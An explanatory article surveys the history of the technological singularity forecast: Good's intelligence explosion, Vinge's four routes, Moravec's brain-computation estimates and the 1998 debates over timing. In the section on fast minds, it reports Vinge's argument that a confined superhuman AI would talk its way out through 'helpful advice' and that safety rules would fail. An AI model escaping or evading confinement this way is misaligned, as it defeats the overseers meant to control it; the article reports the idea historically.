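# The Technological Singularity: The Forecast That Machines Will Take Over the Design of Machines by the Middle of the 21st Century

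## What is the technological singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a predicted point in history after which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology, and technology changes too fast for people to foresee or steer. In most versions, people build machines that design machines better than people can, those machines build even better ones, and human engineers no longer take part. The word "singularity" entered the discussion in an obituary, decades before the best-known forecasts, which date from the 1990s and 2000s and place the event between about 2005 and 2050.

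### An "essential singularity"

Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) as a tribute to the Hungarian-American mathematician, who had died the year before. In it, he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

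Writers on the singularity have relied heavily on that one sentence, so its limits matter. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. Just before the sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science, but he put no quotation marks around the sentence itself, so the word "singularity" could be either man's. Ulam wrote his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, as he admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam, 1957), though he had time afterwards to correct it. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took the word to be von Neumann's own but thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress".

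Both men would have known the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value or no derivative, two of the senses listed by the Singularity Weblog. For example, one divided by *x* is 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, but has no answer at zero. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations make the density of matter infinite. The metaphor can therefore mean that a quantity becomes infinite, or that a rule that worked well up to a certain point stops giving answers there. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible, but complained that the word had led critics to assume that they did and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

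### Good's ultraintelligent machine

By then, people were also discussing the idea that machines might overtake their makers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments. Turing's line doesn't give a particular mechanism, but the British statistician Irving John Good described one in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes. Good argued that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that at this point an "explosion" would clearly occur. He expected the machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. The result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how they handled the job, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human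 beings.

The most widely cited version of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, from 1965. It grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his note, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He opened by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which he defined as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...".

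An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good skipped a step here. A machine that designs better than people do need not, on the face of it, be able to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled the gap. Suppose that people have designed the machine. Then it is something that human designers can produce. But the machine can design something more intelligent than the best that human designers can produce, and "the best that human designers can produce" is at least as good as the machine itself. It follows that the machine can design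 something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then applied similar reasoning to the successor, and to the successor's successor, on the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of doing. (Whether every premise holds is a question for a later section.)

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Later writers have often left out the condition. Chalmers and Sandberg both quote the passage but stop just before it, which makes Good's claim look unconditional. Good had already insisted in 1959 on giving the machines the right aim, so the condition was not an afterthought.

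Good also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", in the text reprinted by organism.earth. He treated the explosion as certain once the machine existed, but put the chance of the machine arriving by 2000 at only somewhat better than even, so a reader can reject the date without rejecting the argument.

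### Three meanings of one word

The word "singularity" has acquired many meanings since Good wrote. Sandberg listed nine, and the Singularity Weblog lists seventeen. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), sorted the discussion into three schools of thought and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

In Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. The core claim is that human intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves on human intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process goes far past human ability before it meets physical limits.

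The singularity can also mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people cannot forecast the future. Vinge, who according to Chalmers introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. By this reasoning, nobody with merely human intelligence can know what a greater intelligence would do, or forecast the future after it arrives.

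The remaining meaning is accelerating change, which most readers know from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the last fifty years are a poor guide to how much will change in the next fifty. The strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can extend to predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

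Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who forecasts 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what lies beyond Vinge's horizon. They are also assuming that the trend will continue unchanged after machines have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

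Some people accept one meaning of the singularity without the others. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky founded, expected Good's intelligence explosion but rejected the timetable, saying that it did not know when the explosion would come. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve it. Von Neumann, if Vinge read him correctly, held nearly the opposite view. He expected accelerating progress and a break in human affairs, but no superhuman intellect to cause it.

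Superhuman machines, and with them Vinge's horizon, could arrive even without any acceleration. Sandberg sketched a model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The machines begin far below people, at levels where observers barely notice differences in ability, then cross the narrow human range and keep going. This would look like a sudden leap, even though the rate of improvement had never changed and no machine had helped to design another.

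Chalmers dealt with the ambiguity by distinguishing three senses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. The moderate sense is Good's chain of machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers used the moderate sense, which matters most for the claim that machines will take over the design of machines.

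### Who does the designing

Machines already help with nearly all design work, so the forecast requires a distinction between helping with design and taking it over. Someone planning a new kitchen with a program on a laptop might try putting the sink under the window. The program draws the room, shows that the oven door will hit the fridge, and adds up the cost. She dislikes the result and tries something else. In machine-assisted design like this, a person chooses what to try and judges the result, and the machine does part of the work in between. Vinge had such tools in mind in 1993 when he mentioned computer-aided design programs that release people from "low-level drudgery".

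Now suppose she types in the measurements, a budget and that five people will eat there, then goes to bed. Overnight the program chooses which layouts to try, works them out, compares them by standards it has set itself, and orders the cupboards for the best one. This is machine-led design, in which machines choose what to try, carry it out and judge the result. She set the goal but did none of the designing. Many cases fall between the two. If the program had produced forty layouts and left her to pick one, the machine would have chosen what to try, but she would have judged the results.

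Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement, a process in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable successor that is in turn better at building AI systems. Even the overnight program would not start such an explosion, because it could design kitchens for a century without getting better at designing them.

This could happen without any single program rewriting itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology, and greater chip production. The loops run at different speeds, since training a new AI model takes less time than building a chip factory. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last.

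### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the later dispute about how fast such a process would go concerns two kinds of growth that look alike in their early years. The first is exponential growth, in which the percentage rate never changes. If a saver puts $1,000 into an account that pays a fixed 5 per cent a year, with interest credited continuously, the balance doubles about every fourteen years. No date is special on this curve, because the balance doubles over any fourteen-year period, whenever it begins.

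In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the amount, as if an account's interest rate rose with its balance. Such an account might pay 5 per cent at $1,000, 10 per cent at $2,000 and 20 per cent at $4,000. The first doubling would take ten years, the next five, and the one after that two and a half. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds 20 years, so the formula reaches infinity at the end of year 20.

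| Years elapsed | Fixed 5 per cent | Rate rises with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,649 | $2,000 |
| 15 | $2,117 | $4,000 |
| 17.5 | $2,399 | $8,000 |
| 19 | $2,586 | $20,000 |
| 19.9 | $2,705 | $200,000 |
| 20 | $2,718 | no finite value |

For the first ten years, a saver who saw only the balances might easily confuse the two accounts. Only the second has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

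Sandberg discusses an equation from the economics of growth that covers both. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. The equation gives the fixed-rate account at φ = 1 and the rising-rate account at φ = 2. For any φ above 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date, even at φ = 1.1, where each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the one before. For φ below 1, knowledge never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

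One early argument about AI has the same form as the second account. In 1996 Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. Two years after these systems match people, their speed doubles. They can now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving, and their total approaches four years. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and pointed out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because designers can become faster without becoming more intelligent.

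Chalmers also pointed out that the laws of physics prevent the series from reaching infinity. Sandberg thought such formulas could still be useful. No bank could honour the second account in its twentieth year, but the formula would have matched every statement until the bank changed the terms. A hyperbolic curve can likewise fit a real process well for a long time, and the date at which it goes to infinity marks roughly when something else must take over.

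## What did its proponents claim in the 1990s?

Five writers gave the forecast its best-known form: Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Yudkowsky, the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick, and Kurzweil. All five expected something more intelligent than an unaided human to appear by about the middle of the twenty-first century. They disagreed about who would then design the machines, how suddenly the change would come, and what would be left for people to do.

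### Vinge's four routes

Vinge first wrote about the idea in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the page. In the piece, Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He also complained that the prospect was already making science fiction harder to write, because an author could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held technology back in the meantime.

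Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this range largely on the trend in computer hardware.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single intelligence. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. But by his own account the first three all depend on better hardware,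 so a long stall in hardware could block all three.

Vinge suspected that intelligence amplification, his term for using networks and interfaces to make people cleverer, was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most people pictured. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so engineers would only have to add to it. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, because programs could already beat almost everyone and few people had asked what a human player might do with that power. He also wanted research on brain implants, and noted that even an implant carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to communicate through menus.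 He thought the internet was moving fastest of all these projects and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

In this scenario, machines never quite take over design. In the kitchen example, the woman stays at her laptop, and more and more of her thinking happens inside it. Eventually it would be hard to say whether she or the program had chosen to put the sink under the window.

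Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was also the safer approach, but he admitted that he had not. One of his readers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved over millions of years to compete with each other, and Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

### Fast minds, deep minds and competition

Vinge used the term "weakly superhuman" for a mind that is like a person's but runs much faster. He used the idea to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who had claimed that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each hour of the jailers' time would give the prisoner about 114 years to think. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come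 up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape.

Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, because speed alone does not produce it. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought that considering strong superhumanity would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity. However, the dog example also casts doubt on his timetable. If running a dog's mind faster does not make it more intelligent, then running a human-level machine faster may only produce human-level research more quickly, and greater intelligence would have to come from something else. The philosopher Max More raised this doubt in 1998. He was sure that AI would reach the human level at some point, but he saw no reason to expect a quick jump beyond it, since human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not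 managed to raise it.

Vinge thought that building rules into the machines would fail, as locking them up would. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and that competitors would build the more capable machine.

Vinge again relied on competition to argue that nobody can prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government in the world understood the threat and feared it. The argument is persuasive about a ban by one country, but for a ban by all countries he also needed the premise that governments could not detect or punish cheating, and he did not argue for it. He did think people might influence how the singularity begins by choosing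 the starting conditions, since small things can trigger an avalanche, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

Vinge expected warning signs of the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, a shrinking elite would do the truly productive work, and long-predicted technological unemployment would finally arrive. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to catch on. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that his imagination might be fading with age.

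Vinge added more signs in 1998. One was that the best research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers. Another, which he called "a powerful clue", was that the builders of very large systems would turn from conventional software engineering to methods borrowed from biology, and would accept some unpredictability in return. He thought that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. His prediction about software methods has held up well, since engineers now train neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

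The event itself might still surprise the people who caused it. Vinge imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters."

### How Vinge thought it could fail

Vinge also tried to work out what people would see if no singularity was coming. He started from an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but they argued about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years. A few thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than scientists generally believe, in which case the hardware might fall short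 by a factor of as much as ten billion.

Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if neurons are that powerful, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right to argue against the possibility of machine minds. In either case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" that the trend required. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993) described the cause more simply as a failure to automate design.

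The reasoning seems to be that each generation of chips has more parts to arrange than the one before, and human designers cannot keep up without help. The trend can therefore continue only if people can make tools clever enough to take over more of the job each time.

People would then have very powerful hardware but no way to push it further. Digital processing of sound and pictures might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up", and there would be no runaway. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He compared it to the future the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

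Vinge was unusually clear about what would count against his forecast. If progress towards machine minds stalled, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the 2000s, because designers would be overwhelmed by complexity unless design itself was automated. Continued improvement would not have been much evidence for the singularity, though, because ordinary design tools without minds might be enough to keep hardware improving for decades.

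### Who designs afterwards, and what becomes of people

Vinge did not expect people to stay in charge. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible, but that it might be less frightening than an outcome in which minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing.

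Vinge worried about even the best outcome, in which people would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe allowed. He thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the mind it started as. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, he said that someone enlarged a billion times would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. When his interviewer, Kevin Kelly, said that this sounded like birth, Vinge agreed, but said it was also "the end of Kevin Kelly."

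Vinge drew a gentler picture in an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he later attached to his replies to critics. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes between very different types, so the losers' solutions survive. Companies merge and break up in a similar way, and their knowledge often outlives them. Vinge imagined billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that join to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller minds, perhaps of human size. In such a world, the designer might exist only until the job is finished, so there may be no lasting answer to who does the designing.

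Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, expected a slower change with a clearer division of labour between people and machines. *Mind Children* (1988) described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. They would build and improve themselves without human help, and biological humanity would eventually fade away, although individuals might transfer their minds into machines. *Robot* (1998) spread the change over several generations of robots, the last of which could do research and run companies by themselves. People would live comfortably on the proceeds. Vinge called this gradual transition a soft takeoff, as opposed to a sudden hard takeoff, and summed up the outcome as one in which "old-style humans get the earth, but hardball competition rules elsewhere".

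Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was the most extreme of the five. A selection of mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes a passage from his *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Besides the shrinking doubling times already described, the passage predicts that ten years after computers match people, human beings will be "a vanishing quantity" in the world's total intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. His actual expectation was bolder. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and something like the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

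Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that he did not know whether it would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. He trusted a superintelligence to work out what was right, and he thought it dangerous for an AI's makers to choose its goals. (In the following decade he came to believe nearly the reverse, that an AI without carefully designed goals would be a mortal danger.) Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with these comments and therefore distrusted his own reaction. He observed that believers in many successful ideologies have claimed they were both good and inevitable, whether or not this was true.

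Broderick named *The Spike* (1997) after the shape accelerating technology makes on a graph. He reported estimates of about 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and thought that the curve would steepen only later, so nobody would enter the Spike within the next decade. He was vaguer than the others about who would do the designing. He expected people with machine-enhanced minds to go on making discoveries, but allowed that some might be only informed spectators. In a later essay on science fiction, Broderick (2012) mentioned both machine self-programming and genetic engineering as ways to escape the slowness of evolution. He seems to have been most interested in the prospect of very long lives, in which people could keep revising themselves. He was also bothered that the dates were so close to those of religious prophecies, and asked whether the whole idea might be a kind of cargo cult.

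Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the smoothest path, with portraits of the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his forecast, machines learn by themselves by 2029 and create much new knowledge with little human help. By 2099 brain implants and software copies of human brains have blurred the line between people and computers, so the designers are both human and machine. Most conscious beings have no permanent body. People who refuse implants cannot keep up with a conversation among those who have them.

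| Writer | Who designs after the change | How abrupt it is | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Superhuman machines, networks or amplified people | Possibly a matter of days or months | Extinction, life as components, or growth beyond recognition |
| Moravec | Robots that build their own successors | Decades | Retirement on Earth, or transfer into machines |
| Yudkowsky | AI that improves itself | An hour to a year | Unknown, and of secondary importance |
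| Broderick | Machines and enhanced people | Slow at first, then steep | Very long lives, much revised |
| Kurzweil | Merged people and machines | Most of a century | Merger with machines |

Only Moravec and Yudkowsky plainly predicted that machines would lead design. Kurzweil expected people to become part of the new designers, and Vinge thought this would be easier to achieve. The usual summary, that machines will replace human engineers, therefore fits Moravec and Yudkowsky much better than Kurzweil and Vinge.

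### Can anyone predict what comes after?

In the 1995 interview, Vinge said that he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University keeps the remark in a collection of early predictions. If it were literally true, Vinge and the other four could not have known most of what they wrote about life afterwards.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) organized a debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he felt that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Good, Moravec and Stent were among the invitees who did not comment. Then, for two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on an email list run by the Extropians, who were enthusiastic about using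 technology to transform human life.

Vinge was used to hearing that human-level machine minds were impossible. This group mostly accepted them and attacked his claim about unknowability.

Hanson made the most damaging objection. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people have language, logic and a general theory of computation, and can use these to describe minds very different from their own. On this view, the ability to understand other minds depends on passing a threshold, which people have already done, and does not fade steadily as the gap in intelligence grows. People should therefore be able to understand a greater mind's general nature, even if not its individual thoughts. A group can also understand things that no single member can.

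Hal Finney, a programmer, thought that even the animal comparison supported Vinge's argument less than Vinge wanted. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it flees from large animals, and this crude model of human behaviour works because some people do try to catch butterflies. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he concluded that people might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that human concepts can express.

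The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction only requires some outcomes to be more likely than others. Ruling outcomes out is also a form of prediction. Physicists have strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light, and in 1982 they discovered that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Both limits would apply to a superintelligence. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast politics or economics after the singularity.

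In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found Hanson's view plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no cleverer than a person. It would base its decisions on what a huge unconscious organisation supplied, much as people rely on mental processes they cannot observe, and from outside it might look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. For the debate, he defended only the milder claim that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past.

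The milder claim is easier to believe and fits better with the rest of what Vinge wrote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that if nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, nobody would have any reason to bring it about one way rather than another. But Vinge had urged people to think about the starting conditions. In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge said that if the transition was gradual, speculation about what superhuman minds would be like was "a matter of life and death".

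Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of technology might produce superhuman minds and a world that nobody today could picture. But he questioned why Vinge expected the minds within a few decades and the unrecognisable world within a few years after that. He read Vinge as arguing that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the growth of the world economy.

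Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's thinking to make a difference, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, at current rates, output might double only every two years. That would be extraordinary growth, but perhaps not enough for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge did not address the question in detail. He wrote that his concept left open what the later world would look like. Hanson gave in with "O.K. Uncle", but complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. The debate produced a concession on predictability but very little on timing.

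Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff arising from many small linked computers. He ranked second the possibility that no singularity would occur, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification, which he preferred and considered an easier route, tied for third with a gentle transition in which people and their machines gradually come to act as one organism.

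### If it does not happen

In 1993 Vinge had suggested that the forecast might fail because people were unable to automate the design of hardware. By 1998 he thought software was the likelier obstacle, and he suggested a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Suppose, for example, that hardware improves from 1,000 times some starting level to 1,000,000 times. The base-10 logarithm goes from 3 to 6, so hardware a thousand times better makes the software only twice as good. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But he thought a writer in 2050 might use something like it to explain why the singularity had obviously never been possible.

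In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) turned this into a history of the future. He gave the talk in February 2007 for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and began by saying that a singularity would make such thinking pointless. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe. But he thought a careful planner should have alternatives, so he described a world in which people never work out how to "do the software".

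Large software projects in this world fail more and more spectacularly, until their owners have to abandon them. A fully automatic air traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same place at the same time. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can properly use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research stagnates next, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stall, so people have wonderful entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that can make proper use of the data. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and described elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity is.

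In his 1993 essay, hardware stalled because people could no longer design it, whereas in this version they still could but no longer want it. Both versions predict that hardware progress will end early if machine intelligence does not arrive, ultimately because people cannot get machines to handle complexity for them.

Vinge then sketched three longer-term futures. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear powers return to a standoff based on mutual assured destruction, and environmental damage makes a war that ends civilisation quite plausible. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone enjoys a high standard of living, and people who live for centuries give society a longer memory. In "The Wheel of Time", natural or man-made disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation, and it recovers each time unless one kills everybody. He thought "The Wheel of Time" much more plausible than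 "The Golden Age".

His main advice for people who might have to manage without superhuman help was to settle other parts of the solar system. Reaching orbit then cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a kilogram, and he urged his audience to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut that cost by at least a factor of ten.

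## How were the dates worked out, and how have they fared?

Most of the dates come from the same kind of calculation. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second a human brain performs, then extends the trend in computer prices to find when a machine of some chosen price will perform as many, a point called hardware parity. A computer as powerful as a brain is not necessarily intelligent, so the forecaster must also judge how much longer it will take to reach intelligence. Moravec worked mainly on the brain estimate and Kurzweil on the price trend. Vinge relied largely on Moravec for both.

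### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. The human retina is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so making a million detections ten times a second takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions a second).

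He then scaled up by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. The ratio is rough even by his own measurements. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and the brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres. Those figures show only that the ratio is at least 30,000.

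Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were about equal. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If the retina had led him to a figure of a billion MIPS, he could have said that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

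He also compared the memory of brains and computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and the same ratio gives 100 million MIPS for the brain. This check works only if brains have the same ratio of memory to speed as the computers people buy.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS.

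By his account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Doubling every year would raise that to about 1,000 MIPS by 2000. A further 100,000-fold increase would take 16.6 more doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Years needed from 2000 | Hardware parity for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 25 | 2025 |
| 24 months | 33 | 2033 |

Moravec observed that computing power had doubled every two years for decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought his graph showed hints that doubling times would get even shorter. His forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS "before 2030" was therefore more cautious than his reading of the trend.

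### How much the brain estimate matters

The journal published replies to the paper, beginning with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Sandberg, another contributor, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also preferred to scale up by number of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this was a slip, because a smaller ratio lowers the estimate.

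Sandberg's separate estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons and assumed that each connects to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the cortex performs the equivalent of 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. This is 100 times Moravec's figure and would delay parity by ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

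Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should get the most computing out of each cubic centimetre, whatever the number of cells. He accepted that his estimate could be too high or too low. The retina may be unusually efficient because vision matters so much, or unusually inefficient because it has to be thin and transparent.

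Estimates of the gap at the 1992 workshop had differed far more, from at most three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to as many as ten. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the largest computers would reach parity in about 2007 by the lowest estimate and about 2042 by the highest, a difference of 35 years.

### Does hardware set the pace?

Moravec's date for intelligent machines also depends on AI improving about as fast as researchers' computers do. His main evidence was a long stall in AI progress. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept using machines of about 1 MIPS because they had less and less money to spend on each one. After 1990 their computers doubled in power every year. Programs soon began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across country.

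Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields that gave Moravec his best examples (chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition) because they expected computing power to be the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the knowledge built into a program. Progress in the fields they avoided is therefore poor evidence that faster computers would help with the problems they chose.

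Moravec replied that moving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, although the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. On knowledge, he thought the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases, but he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under existing conditions.

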